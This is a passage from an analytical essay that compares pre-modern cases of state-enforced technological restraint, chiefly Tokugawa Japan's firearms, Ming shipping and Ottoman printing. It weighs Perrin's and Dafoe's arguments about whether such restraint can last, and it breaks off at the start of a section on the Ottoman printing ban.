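# What pre-modern cases reveal about state-enforced technological restraint

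## The cases and the words used to compare them

State-enforced technological restraint occurs when a government deliberately holds back something that its subjects know how to make or use. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. Many of Maas's examples come from the twentieth century, including abandoned nuclear weapons programmes and military weather control. The pre-modern examples are fewer. Writers have used them to explain why Europe industrialised before China or the Ottoman Empire, to argue that humanity could control nuclear weapons, and more recently to ask whether anyone could slow the development of artificial intelligence.

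The same five stories recur in these arguments. In their popular form, which is not always the accurate one, they run as follows.

### Five stories as people usually tell them

The first Westerners to land in Japan brought guns in 1543. Within a decade or two, Japanese smiths were making and improving the matchlock, a gun fired by a burning cord, and by 1575 it had beaten the sword in battle. After 1637, the Japanese turned their backs on guns for over two hundred years, as Kirkus Reviews (1979) put it in a notice of Noel Perrin's book on the subject. The Tokugawa family ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867 through a military government called the shogunate.

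The Chinese case concerns ships. Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors sent seven large fleets abroad. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson write in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that the first carried 27,800 men. In *Disunity is strength*, published in Prospect, Jared Diamond writes that a court faction hostile to the voyages then won a power struggle, stopped the fleets, dismantled the shipyards and banned ocean-going shipping.

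In the Ottoman Empire, Sultan Bayezid II forbade Muslims to print in Arabic in 1485, and Selim I renewed the order in 1515. In 1727, almost three centuries after printing began in Western Europe, Ahmed III finally let İbrahim Müteferrika open a press for works in Ottoman Turkish, which was then written in Arabic script.

In one story about the medieval Church, Pope Innocent II and a council of at least five hundred churchmen met in Rome in 1139 and outlawed the crossbow as too murderous for Christians to use against one another, but Christian princes ignored the ban.

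Two Roman anecdotes are usually cited together. An inventor showed the emperor Tiberius an unbreakable glass, and Tiberius had him killed for fear that gold would lose its value. Some decades later, Vespasian turned down a cheap way of moving heavy columns because hauling them gave the poor work.

| Place | Ruler in the story | Technology | Alleged order | End of the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
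| Japan | Tokugawa shoguns | Firearms | A ban, or a general turning away, after 1637 | Arrival of Perry's American warships, 1853 |
| Ming China | Emperors after Yongle (died 1424) | Ocean-going ships | No more fleets after 1433; building seagoing ships illegal by 1436 | Overseas trade legal again in 1567 |
| Ottoman Empire | Bayezid II and Selim I | Printing in Arabic script | Edicts of 1485 and 1515 | Ahmed III's permission of 1727 |
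| Western Christendom | Innocent II, with a Church council | Crossbow | Canon of 1139 | None in the story |
| Rome | Tiberius (AD 14–37) | Unbreakable glass | Killing of the inventor | None; the invention vanished |
| Rome | Vespasian (AD 69–79) | Device for moving columns | Refusal to use it | None in the story |

Retellings often change the details. Acemoglu attributes the story of the glassmaker's killing to Pliny the Elder, but Pliny wrote only that someone destroyed the inventor's workshop, and he introduced even that as a tale. The beheading comes from a comic novel by Petronius. The Center for Inquiry (1995), an American sceptics' organisation, printed the two passages together, which makes the difference easy to see.

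### What counts as giving a technology up

"Ban" is too loose a word for what happens in these stories. Some rulers destroy a thing, some restrict it to certain people, and one merely declines to buy it.

*Renunciation* means that a society gives up a technology that it already has and could still use. *Suppression* means that a ruler deliberately stops or limits the making, use or improvement of a technology. Either can occur without the other. If Christian princes ignored the Church's canon, the Church attempted suppression but no renunciation followed. If Tiberius really did destroy the unbreakable glass, he suppressed it, but Roman society renounced nothing, since only one workshop had ever had the glass. Of the five cases, only Japan's is popularly told as a whole society giving up a technology that its armies had already mastered, so it carries more weight in these arguments than the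 others.

*Non-adoption* means that people know of a technology but do not take it up, for reasons such as cost or low demand, and no ruler has forbidden it. Outside observers, and sometimes the people involved, can find it hard to tell non-adoption from a ban. Maas gives the example of mechanised sawmills in England, which investors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

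Vespasian's refusal to use a device for moving columns is also closer to non-adoption than to suppression. In *The Life of Vespasian*, written around AD 120, Suetonius says the emperor rewarded the engineer handsomely but declined to use the device, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons." Suetonius mentions no ban on selling it to somebody else. Acemoglu nevertheless treats the episode as a ruler blocking innovation. This reading is partly justified, because the Roman state was the main mover of columns, and an invention with only one possible customer can fail if that customer refuses it. Elizabeth I's refusal in 1589 to grant William Lee a patent for his knitting machine is similarly ambiguous. She feared the machine would make beggars of her subjects, but she only withheld a privilege from Lee and did not forbid the machine.

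Two other kinds of rule resemble renunciation but are close to its opposite. Under *regulation of ownership*, a ruler decides who may have a thing. A *state monopoly* is a strict version in which only makers licensed by the ruler may produce it. Suppose a government confiscates guns from townspeople, licenses a few to hunters, and keeps several thousand in its own armouries. By the definition above, it has suppressed private ownership, but it has not renounced guns, because gunsmiths still make them, soldiers still train with them, and the government could quickly issue more. The government has probably grown stronger at home, because its subjects can no longer shoot back, so its conduct is poor evidence that a state will accept weakness for the sake of safety.

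The other is secrecy towards foreigners. An *export ban* is a rule against selling goods, materials or know-how abroad while the state goes on using them itself. The ban involves no self-denial, and a ruler who guards a weapon this way values it highly. Export bans still matter to the comparison because they show whether a government can stop knowledge from spreading, which any lasting restraint also requires.

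### Four questions to put to each case

In a surprising number of these stories, it is unclear whether there was an order at all. Kirkus Reviews described the Japanese turning away from guns and mentioned no decree, while Maas, more than forty years later, lists the same episode as a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban". On China, Diamond's *How to Get Rich* attributes the end of the fleets to a new emperor who came to the throne in 1432. In Acemoglu's chronology, no emperor took the throne that year. Xuande, who succeeded in the 1420s, was still reigning and allowed one more voyage in 1433. The mistaken date suggests that Diamond was not working from the text of an order, though it does not prove that no order existed.

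Where an order did exist, the next question is whether it forbade the technology itself or only some users or uses. The Ottoman story has at least two versions. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* quotes the historian Caroline Finkel, who says Bayezid banned all printing on pain of death. In Acemoglu's version, the ban applied only to Muslims printing in Arabic. According to History of Information, David and Samuel ibn Nahmias, Jewish refugees from Spain, completed a Hebrew law book on their press in Constantinople in December 1493, while Bayezid was sultan. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on all printing. It also means Acemoglu can't be right that Ahmed III allowed the empire's first press in 1727. At most, it was the first press for Muslims and for the Arabic script.

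In Norman Tanner's translation, in EWTN's *History and Text*, the crossbow canon forbids the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" against "Christians and Catholics". It therefore covers ordinary bows too, but not shooting at non-Christians. It does not tell anyone to stop making crossbows or to hand them in. A commentary hosted by Fordham University instead translates the weapons as those of "slingers and archers" and interprets the canon as aimed at shooting contests for wagers. That interpretation fits awkwardly with the words "against Christians", though the council did condemn tournaments in another canon.

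Enforcement differed between the cases. The canon's penalty was anathema, a solemn exclusion from the Church, which deters only people who fear it. Ming emperors had harsher penalties. Acemoglu reports that Hongwu, the first of them, executed hundreds of people accused of turning official tribute missions into trading ventures. Executions show that a government was serious about its order, but also that it still suspected many people of breaking it long after it was issued. The same is true of an edict that a later ruler has to repeat.

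The hardest question is *whether the technology would have spread without the order*. Cases where a ruler lifted a restriction offer some evidence. Ahmed III actively encouraged Müteferrika's press. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, he listed as many as ten benefits of printing in his decree and looked forward to books becoming numerous. But Müteferrika printed only seventeen titles between 1729 and 1743, his family printed seven more before giving up in 1797, and printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century.

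Permission to print produced only about two dozen books in seventy years, fewer than we would expect if an order had been holding back many eager printers and readers. Low demand is the obvious possible explanation, but religious oversight and the interests of scribes may also have limited printing. Religious scholars had to oversee the proofreading of whatever Müteferrika printed, and Istanbul reportedly had eighty thousand scribes whose livelihoods were at risk. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* contrasts the long wait for printing with the Ottomans' quick adoption of new military technology, which rules out a general dislike of novelty.

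### Rulers, neighbours and rivals

Whether an order could work depended partly on how far it reached. Under *central rule*, one government's orders bind all the producers in a region. In Diamond's account, a single emperor governed all of China, so a single decision to dismantle the shipyards applied everywhere, and the craft of building ocean-going ships died out. A *fragmented state system* is a region divided among several independent rulers. Europe is the standard example. Diamond notes that some European princes refused printing or guns, but Renaissance Europe had some two thousand small states, and a refusal in one did not bind the others.

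Japan belongs under both headings at different dates. The historian Stephen Morillo argues in *Guns and Government* (1995) that sixteenth-century Japan was in practice a set of warring independent states, and should be compared with Europe as a whole rather than with France or England. Guns arrived during these wars. Ambitious lords bought them, then had them made, and by the early 1560s muskets were starting to matter in battle. Three successive warlords, the last of them Tokugawa Ieyasu, then unified the country, and around 1640 the shogunate closed Japan to most outsiders.

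The lords, however, kept their territories, called *domains*, which they governed under the shogunate. Morillo describes Tokugawa Japan as a carefully managed federation of these domains, not a fully integrated state. Central rule therefore comes in degrees, and it is unclear how much control the shogun had over a gunsmith in a distant domain. Morillo also observes that military innovation nearly stopped once the lords no longer fought one another, a slowdown that could have happened without a ban.

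An *external rival* is a foreign power able to exploit a state's technological weakness. This differs from fragmentation, because a united state can still have dangerous neighbours. Nineteenth-century Russia is a clear example, though it is later than the five cases. Its ministers held back railways because they feared that mobility would unsettle the social order. According to Acemoglu, they reversed the policy only after Britain, France and the Ottomans had beaten Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–1856. Japan's shoguns, by contrast, faced no comparable foreign threat for two centuries.

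### Three positions

People who argue over these cases take three main positions, and someone can accept one for Japan and another for the Ottomans. The hopeful position is that states can give up technologies, even useful weapons. The Nippon Foundation's account of Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) includes the proposal that Japan's experience should be a model for controlling nuclear arms. A more pessimistic position, which Diamond's contrast between China and Europe supports, is that restraint eventually fails because whoever refuses a technology loses ground to rivals who do not. The third position is that many of the renunciations never happened, and its adherents base this on a return to the documents. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017), for example, traces the claim that two sultans prohibited printing to a rumour that began in early modern Europe.

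## The argument that a state can give up a technology

Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, made the best-known case that a state can give up a useful weapon. His short book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) grew out of his service in the Korean War. According to the Nippon Foundation, he learned that a Japanese army carrying guns had reached the Chinese border centuries before the Americans did. He had pictured samurai with two swords, and he wanted to know why they had stopped using firearms.

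Perrin read no Japanese. In *Noel Perrins book Giving Up the Gun*, a defence of the book on an online forum, the collector estcrh (2016) says that Perrin relied on translators, had a year's Guggenheim fellowship to assemble the material, and drew on seven or eight hundred sources.

### How Perrin tells the story

Perrin's argument depends on how thoroughly the Japanese had adopted the gun. The historian Richard Watt (1979) repeats Perrin's main figures in *A Giant Step Back*, a review for Dartmouth's alumni magazine. One side in a battle of 1575 could field 10,000 men with guns, and some twenty years later the Japanese could land 40,000 matchlockmen in Korea. Perrin thought that by then Japan probably surpassed every European nation in the number and quality of its guns and the skill of its gunners, though not in artillery. If he was right, ignorance and incompetence cannot explain what followed.

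A reviewer at Kirkus Reviews was struck by how slowly and patiently the shogunate got rid of guns, without ever formally banning them. The blogger lupusyonderboy summarises the method in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. In 1607 the government ordered makers of guns and powder to move to the town of Nagahama and get approval for each order before filling it. A Commissioner of Guns approved almost no orders except the shogun's own. The shogun also encouraged gunsmiths to comply by paying them even when they made nothing, but the pay was low, and many turned to making swords.

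For most of the eighteenth century, the government's standing order alternated between 35 large matchlocks one year and 250 small ones the next. At that pace, equipping a force the size of the one that fought in 1575 would have taken about seventy years. In Perrin's account, this state monopoly became a means of suppression because the government was the only permitted customer and bought so few guns.

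Perrin also had evidence that the Japanese knew about more advanced guns. Dutch traders gave the shogun a dozen flintlock pistols in 1636, and in 1643 samurai aboard a Dutch ship fired flintlock muskets. A flintlock strikes its own spark and needs no burning cord, yet Japanese smiths did not switch to making them. Perrin wrote that the shogun "was simply not interested."

His most vivid witness, the American naval officer John Rodgers, is less reliable. Rodgers landed in 1855 on Tanegashima, the island where the Portuguese had first brought guns ashore, and wrote that its people "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms." But he was a passing visitor to a country that had kept foreigners out for two centuries, and he had little way of knowing what the islanders kept at home.

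### Why Japan and not Europe

Perrin acknowledged that Europe also had a backlash against firearms, so his reasons have to explain why the backlash succeeded in Japan but failed in Europe.

Watt took the size of the warrior class to be the main reason Japan gave up the gun. Japan had a very large number of samurai. They had spent long careers mastering the sword, bow and spear, and now faced peasants with matchlocks and a few weeks' or months' training. Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, a magazine review, quotes Perrin on the shock of finding that "a farmer with a gun could kill the toughest Samurai." A large and powerful class therefore had a direct interest in getting rid of the weapon.

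The sword also had a symbolic value that the gun lacked. Japanese smiths made the best swords in the world, and a samurai's sword marked his rank. lupusyonderboy points out that commanders had to force samurai to carry guns, whereas the largest samurai rebellion of the later nineteenth century broke out within a year of a ban on wearing swords in public. Perrin added that the Japanese found swordplay beautiful and a gunner's postures ungraceful. He also described a reaction against foreign ideas, in which the Japanese came to associate guns with Christianity and commerce and to despise all three.

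The difficulty of invading Japan is a different sort of reason. Foreigners had come to see Japan as a strong country they could not hope to invade. This explains why the Japanese could safely neglect guns, while the other reasons explain why some of them wanted to. The distinction helps with a criticism in the Nippon Foundation's essay, that it is implausible for a nation to settle its readiness for war on ethical or aesthetic grounds alone. A nation probably would not do that unless it already felt safe.

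One of Perrin's stories supports that reading. Japanese armies used to exchange ritual compliments before fighting. As estcrh (2016) retells it, a force with matchlocks lost a battle in 1548 because it observed the custom and did not have its guns ready. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga skipped the compliments, hid his gunners behind breastworks and won. While the lords were still at war, firepower took priority over etiquette within a generation, and distaste for the gun could shape policy only once the fighting had stopped.

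### A book for the nuclear age

Perrin wrote for readers who feared nuclear war. Rain reviewed his book together with *The Dangers of Nuclear War*, a collection by scientists, military leaders and policy designers, and recommended reading Perrin first. In an afterword, Perrin argued against the idea that people will inevitably use whatever they learn to make, so that once they can alter DNA, for example, they will never stop. He thought people who talk this way treat progress as half divine, when it is "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop."

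It is less clear how much Perrin wanted to prove with the Japanese case. In one place he conceded that it was "no exact analogy" to the nuclear dilemma, but in the passage that the Nippon Foundation quotes, he called it a model for the whole world. If his account is true, it shows that a state can give up a technology, but a model also has to work elsewhere. Perrin thought Japan's experience was unique in the history of technology, which gives little reason to expect that others could repeat it.

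He also concluded that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life." Watt could not see how the episode proved this, and his doubt is fair. Tokugawa Japan's prosperity is evidence against the fear that a society must decline if it stops one technology. But guns are an expense to a country at peace, so doing without them is weak evidence about what happens when a country gives up a technology its economy depends on.

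General readers liked Perrin's book. The bookseller ValoreBooks reprints praise from the New Republic and the Washington Post, and an MIT class used four chapters to ask whether Western culture could give up a destructive technology that gives some group power (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2003). Historians of Japan were much less impressed. Conrad Totman wrote in a review that "guns went out of style because war ended," and Peter Lorge later called Perrin's view "simply wrong." Enomoto (2018) writes in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have argued since the 1980s that neither the facts nor the archives support it.

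### A strong claim and a weaker one

Some of this disagreement comes from conflating two claims. The strong claim is that Japan abandoned guns. Enomoto reads Perrin as saying that the country became almost entirely gun-free after 1637. estcrh denies that Perrin ever alleged total abandonment, though Perrin's title suggests it. The strong claim still circulates. Karp (2017) wrote on a policy website that Japan eradicated "virtually all firearms" four centuries ago.

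Alexander Astroth, whom lupusyonderboy quotes at length, makes a narrower claim. He argues that Japan stopped making and improving guns in the seventeenth century because the shogunate deliberately ended both, not because peace had made guns irrelevant. On his account, the controls kept the lords from obtaining firearms at home or abroad. With no rival guns to match, the shogunate had no need to make any itself. The strong claim alleges what this report calls a *renunciation*, whereas Astroth describes a *suppression*. In *Not giving up the gun*, an online discussion of Astroth's article, a collector replying to BIG (2018) wrote that the shogunate kept the gun but stopped seeking more modern ones, and that many domains went on developing the matchlock.

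The strong claim requires that guns nearly vanished from Japanese life, among farmers and hunters as well as soldiers, and that the Japanese chose this while they still had a use for guns. It is false if villagers kept shooting boar and deer, as Enomoto reports.

Astroth's claim could be true however many old matchlocks remained in barns and storehouses. It assumes that the shogunate's orders reached most of the gunsmiths, and that without those orders the lords would have kept buying guns and the smiths would have kept improving them, even in peacetime. Totman and Lorge deny the second assumption.

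Some evidence favours Astroth here. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a Japanese government text, describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then set up a hidden works in his domain. He would have had little reason for secrecy if guns had merely gone out of style. But the hidden works also means that the shogunate did not control all production, so "ceased" is too strong. In the forum discussion that estcrh began, Ian Bottomley mentions that officials searched every Dutch ship for weapons and held what they found until the ship sailed. That looks like a policy of keeping foreign guns out, and it makes the shogun's indifference to flintlocks seem more deliberate.

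*Displaying Authority* (Lauro 2012), a thesis on guns in Tokugawa ceremony, takes a position between the two camps. It rejects the idea of a "reversion to the sword" and finds that gun manufacture continued, but accepts that production and military technology declined. It attributes the decline to a combination of the lack of war, the shogunate's restrictions and limited contact with the outside world. This is more plausible than either camp's explanation alone, since a shogunate that wanted few guns would have found it much easier to enforce its rules on lords who were not fighting.

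### Lessons for gun control

Later writers took the strong claim as settled and asked how Japan had managed it. Enomoto's main example is a 2012 book chapter on controlling small arms by Michael Ashkenazi, a researcher at the Bonn International Centre for Conversion. Ashkenazi starts with a 1588 decree in which the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered everyone outside the warrior class to hand in their weapons, and he credits the shogunate with completing the disarmament. He derives four factors from the case.

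1. Authorities should treat firearms and violence as separate problems. Japan's rulers left violence an outlet: a warrior could kill someone of lower class if he reported it fully and had used no gun.
2. Local leaders need a stake in the policy. The domains helped the shogunate because an armed populace would have threatened them too.
3. Control has to become part of an ethos. The Japanese came to regard guns as unmanly and dishonourable, and Ashkenazi suspects that this emotional or ideological backing may be among the most critical elements.
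4. People must feel safe before they will do without guns.

Each of these is sensible advice, and might be even if the history behind it were wrong. But Japan is poor evidence for some of it. Lauro describes lords displaying guns in their audience rooms and carrying them in wedding and funeral processions, which they would not have done if they had thought guns dishonourable. Shooting schools also spread as marksmanship became one of the recognised martial arts.

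The second factor also fits poorly with Astroth's account, in which the shogunate most wanted to disarm the lords. Both can be true, because a lord might gladly take guns from his peasants while hiding his own from the shogun. But Ashkenazi treats the lords as partners in policing a population, which is the problem of domestic gun control. The problem of nuclear arms that Perrin had in mind is much closer to Astroth's account, where a stronger power supervises potential rivals.

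Other writers have drawn different lessons from the story. Kenki Adachi, a scholar of international relations, explains the supposed prohibition by "norm-grafting", in which people accept a new rule because they associate it with one they already hold, in this case the samurai code and its cult of the sword. David Kopel, an American advocate of gun rights, also accepts Perrin's history but thinks disarmament worked because Japan was an isolated island under a harsh dictatorship. He concludes that Western democracies could not necessarily copy it and should not want to.

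### A closed country at peace

Watt made a similar point when the book came out, without Kopel's politics. He wrote that the Japanese gave up the gun during a prolonged peace, in a feudal society and a closed nation. He was not at all sure that such an oddity could establish that technology can be controlled.

Perrin's defenders can answer that he was attacking the universal claim that every technology, once developed, will inevitably be used. One real exception does refute that claim, however odd its circumstances. But this shows less than Perrin wanted, because his opponent can instead claim that use is inevitable *among states that compete*, and Tokugawa Japan is not a counterexample to that narrower claim.

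A better reply is that the peace and the closure were partly the shogunate's own work. It took hostages from the lords, limited their fortifications, placed loyal men among them and cut them off from foreign suppliers. Restraint on guns was one part of this larger system for preventing war. lupusyonderboy goes further and argues that Japan is interesting because it was closed. A country that bans guns today is still surrounded by a world full of them, whereas Tokugawa Japan was about as close to a sealed system as a complex society gets. The Earth is also a sealed system, since no enemy could arrive from outside it. lupusyonderboy also answers the objection that guns in Japan only became irrelevant, saying it would be good enough if the world scrapped its nuclear weapons because they had become irrelevant.

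Japan would still be an example of a state giving up a technology, but this defence describes a victor disarming rivals it had already beaten, whereas Perrin described a people choosing to put down a weapon. No government has the power over today's nuclear states that the shogun had over the lords. The shogunate's restrictions were not absolute either. By the middle of the nineteenth century it was alarmed at how far its weapons had fallen behind and was urging the lords to make their own guns, but it had run out of money and its gunmaking industry had withered.

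## The argument that rival states eventually override restraint

Perrin was interested in how long Japan held out, while Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, is more interested in why it stopped. His 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*, explains this with a theory he calls *military–economic adaptationism*, which he restated in a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. According to the theory, a society can do as it likes with a new technology until a competitor uses it to gain wealth or military power, and then the society has to follow or lose out.

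Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society regardless of what people want. Scholars mostly use the phrase as a criticism. Dafoe says that when he began his doctorate at Cornell, people in his department told him that nobody serious held the view. But he wanted to explain patterns that continue for centuries even though many people resist parts of them. Transport gets faster, materials get more durable, and archaeologists find simpler societies the deeper they dig.

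### How a free choice becomes a forced one

Historians of technology have a saying that technology only opens a door. Dafoe accepts this, but adds that military and economic competition "forces us through". When a technology first appears, many groups can ignore it, forbid it or keep it for ceremonies. Then one group uses it in a way that brings an advantage. As that group grows richer or stronger, each of its neighbours must either adopt the technology or lose resources to the group that has it. Either way, the technology ends up in use across the region, even if nobody likes it.

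*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a much older sequence of this kind. Riders on the Eurasian steppe combined horses with powerful bows and iron-tipped arrows. The farming societies to their south had to find defences against them and often took up riding, which put pressure on societies further away. The process took several centuries.

Dafoe arranges such pressures in *levels of selection*, where selection works roughly as it does in biology, with some ways of living lasting and spreading while others disappear. From bottom to top, the levels are psychology and local circumstances, culture, economic and military competition, and the natural environment. The environment is at the top because a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its land. Each level limits the choices available at the levels below it. Two people who want to make a new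 kind of art need only their own ideas, but to spread it everywhere they need money and the tolerance of other groups.

Most of Perrin's reasons for Japan's turn away from guns belong to the lower levels. The samurai's attachment to the sword and their distaste for a gunner's postures could decide the matter only while no rival made those preferences a military disadvantage. Dafoe (2022) later generalised this point as *value erosion* in a handbook chapter on AI governance. Competition pushes people to sacrifice anything they value that hurts their performance in a high-stakes contest, as restraint nearly always does.

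### Acting on a threat before any war

Wars are rare, and most rulers who buy new weapons have not just lost a battle. According to Dafoe, they buy them because they anticipate defeat. He borrows the idea of *vicarious selection* from a historian of aviation, who pointed out that engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building one aeroplane after another to see which ones crash. In the same way, a ruler can study a neighbour's army, foresee losing to it, and copy its guns before any battle takes place.

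Statistical evidence supports this part of the theory. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders adopt foreign technology to avoid attack or coercion by other states. They examined the past two hundred years and found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated among a few states. Changes in the concentration of power affected later adoption, and government policies to promote technology were related to worries about rising competition. This evidence suggests that the pressure to adopt is real, but that holding back is easier in some periods than in others. The study's period overlaps with only the last few decades of Japan's restraint.

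Anticipation also makes the theory harder to test, because a threat that a ruler anticipates is hard to distinguish from an ideology. Dafoe concedes that someone could equally attribute the behaviour to a belief in capitalism or in military greatness. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing. If ministers buy a weapon because they believe it will decide the next war, that belief partly explains the purchase, but it may be wrong, and nobody can check it if the war never comes.

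### Perry's arrival and the Meiji Restoration

To get around this problem, Dafoe looked for a case in which the pressure came so suddenly from outside that it couldn't be mistaken for a change of ideas at home. He chose Tokugawa Japan, which the AI company Mechanize later used for a similar purpose. His account of the shogunate's controls on gunmakers resembles Perrin's, and it ends with the statement that "the technology was forgotten." The section on Japan tests that claim, but the theory requires only that Japan fell far behind.

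In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in Japan with orders to open it to trade. His steamships gave off black smoke and moved against the wind without sails. As Dafoe tells it, Perry demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He told them he would return in a year with more ships.

Fifteen years of upheaval followed, as rival groups fought over how to respond. In 1868, opponents of the shogunate overthrew it and formed a new government in the emperor's name, which became known as the Meiji Restoration. The new rulers sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry. Dafoe measures their success by the Second World War, when Japan fought the United States and Britain for control of Asia. Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 supports his point better, because it came only 37 years after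 the Restoration.

Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as Western powers chose not to force a different one. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that even this much freedom depended on the sea's protection, whereas a country on the Asian steppe would have feared invasion all along.

Japan's supposed turn away from guns began in 1637, 216 years before Perry arrived. The Restoration came 15 years after his arrival, so the restraint lasted about fourteen times as long as its collapse.

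| Period | Length | Read as success | Read as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1637–1853 | 216 years | Eight or nine generations without an arms race in guns | Two centuries in which no foreign power put the policy to the test |
| 1853–1868 | 15 years | Japan changed course in time to stay independent | The policy and the government behind it both fell once a strong rival arrived |

Which reading is right depends on what the restraint was meant to achieve. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Most people would consider a policy that held them back for another 216 years a triumph, but the same span would not reassure someone who wanted a technology gone for good. Dafoe can also argue that the 216 years do not count against the theory, because Japan had no rival within reach. But then the case properly tests the theory only once, in 1853.

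That trial may also have had little to do with guns. Perry's advantage lay in steam and heavy cannon, and Japan would still have had no steam navy if it had kept making matchlocks by the thousand. China and the Ottoman Empire never gave up firearms, yet both had to make concessions to industrial powers in the same century. *Myths of military revolution*, an article on European expansion, argues that military innovations explain little of the West's spread before the Industrial Revolution, and that Europeans relied on local allies and deferred to powerful non-Western states. If that is right, for most of the 216 years no European power could have taken much advantage of Japan's ageing guns. Perry's arrival is good evidence that an industrial state could impose its will on one that had not industrialised, but weaker evidence that Japan was exposed because of its restraint on guns.

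### A prediction without a deadline

The claim that rival states "eventually" override restraint is a weak prediction because it sets no deadline. Its supporters can use it to explain any restraint that has ended and say that any surviving one will end later.

Even if rivals eventually override every restraint, some restraints could last for centuries. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance *p* that rivals will force a state to drop its restraint. The chance that the restraint survives *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any *p* above zero. So restraint fails eventually whether *p* is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, but the average wait is 1/*p*, which is ten years in the first case and a thousand in the second. A restraint as long as Japan's would be practically impossible at 10 per cent, but would have about an 11 per cent chance at 1 per cent and about an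 81 per cent chance at 0.1 per cent. Anyone deciding whether restraint is worth attempting needs to know *p*, which Dafoe's theory does not provide. In reality *p* also changes, and Japan's must have risen steeply once steamships could cross the Pacific.

The theory works better as a set of comparisons. If it is right, restraint should be shorter where more rivals are within reach, and it should end when a rival becomes able to do harm rather than when people at home change their minds. A state that gave up a decisive weapon despite having strong neighbours, and lost nothing by it for centuries, would count against Dafoe's argument. Milner and Solstad's finding about the speed of adoption is a test of this sort, and the economic historian Philip Hoffman's formal model of military competition makes the conditions more exact.

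### Long periods of peace

Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not choose its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, and that a more global culture may have changed how selection works. He still thought that warning about losing ground to an adversary can get domestic reforms passed in almost any country.

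Dafoe took his example, the British electricity system, from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long kept small local power systems, which suited its attachment to local control. Dafoe says it moved towards a national grid only around the Second World War, when the cost of the old arrangement became excessive. The dates fit the economic half of his theory better than the military half, because Parliament set up the body that built the grid during peacetime, in 1926.

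*Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, argues that war selects for strong government rather than causing it. It notes that rulers often push through administrative reforms in peacetime, for economic or legal reasons unrelated to any foreign threat, while some states suffer terrible wars and stay weak. If the same is true of technology, a state may adopt or refuse a weapon for any reason, and a later war determines which choices survive. The theory that rival states eventually override restraint would then be consistent with two centuries of peace, but it would predict very little about what a state will do during them.

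The argument has more difficulty explaining restraint among active rivals. Dafoe himself cites the taboo that has held back the use of nuclear weapons since 1945, even though the states that owned them competed intensely. His 2022 chapter suggests a partial explanation. Once a state could be sure of retaliating after an attack, more nuclear weapons added little to its strength, whereas he expects improvements in AI to keep bringing an advantage. This explains limits on the size of arsenals better than it explains why nobody has used the weapons. It does usefully narrow the theory to the claim that rivals override restraint when more of the technology would give one of them an advantage, but may not otherwise.

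### Large scales and small ones

Historians and sociologists who stress individual choices, often called *social constructivists*, doubt that any such force exists. They study how people made decisions about a technology. Early bicycle makers, for example, had competing ideas of what a bicycle should be, and nothing guaranteed which one would win. In the historical records, constructivists find people acting on their interests and beliefs, and no separate technological force directing them. They also worry about determinism's effect on the public, because people who hear that a technology is inevitable may stop asking for a different one.

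Dafoe answers that the two sides study different scales. Scholars who study a workshop or a committee tend to find choice, while those who study continents over centuries tend to find patterns that no individual controls. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. Experts on wind and on thrown stones would be wrong to dismiss this observation just because nobody yet knew how the Moon could move water. But the comparison makes his theory look stronger than it is, because an observer of the Moon can predict the hour of the next high tide, and his theory cannot predict events that precisely.

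Turchin and colleagues provide better support for the claim about scale. They recorded the presence or absence of 46 military technologies in 373 pre-industrial polities, from villages to empires, in 35 regions over almost 10,000 years. World population, connections to other regions, and the spread of iron and cavalry all predicted how advanced a region's weapons were. A polity's own population, territory and quality of government mattered little. Dafoe would expect this result if the decisions of single states have little effect in the long run. But the researchers measured connection by distance from the Silk Routes, the trade routes across Eurasia, which is a better measure of contact between societies than of threat. They also sampled each region only once a century, so Japan's 216 years would amount to two observations.

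Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments, which was one of his reasons for joining DeepMind. A constructivist could say the same of 1853. The American government chose to send Perry, and steamships did not determine that Japan would respond by restoring an emperor, so both the timing and the form of the change depended on choices. But the evidence favours Dafoe on the separate question of whether somebody would have forced Japan open. In August 1853, the month after Perry left, a Russian squadron under Admiral Putyatin reached Nagasaki to ask for trade as well.

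## The argument that many renunciations never happened

Perrin and Dafoe drew different lessons from Japan, but both assumed that a government had restricted firearms. Sceptical historians test such assumptions by looking for the order behind a famous renunciation, and sometimes they find only a rumour written down generations later. Their most thorough work is on Ottoman printing.

### The decree that nobody has found

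According to Blair (2023), a historian of the book who taught Schwartz at Harvard, the research began when Schwartz was reading for a graduate examination and came across a sentence about Bayezid II's ban of 1485. Schwartz had seen many Ottoman decrees but never that one, so she went looking for it.

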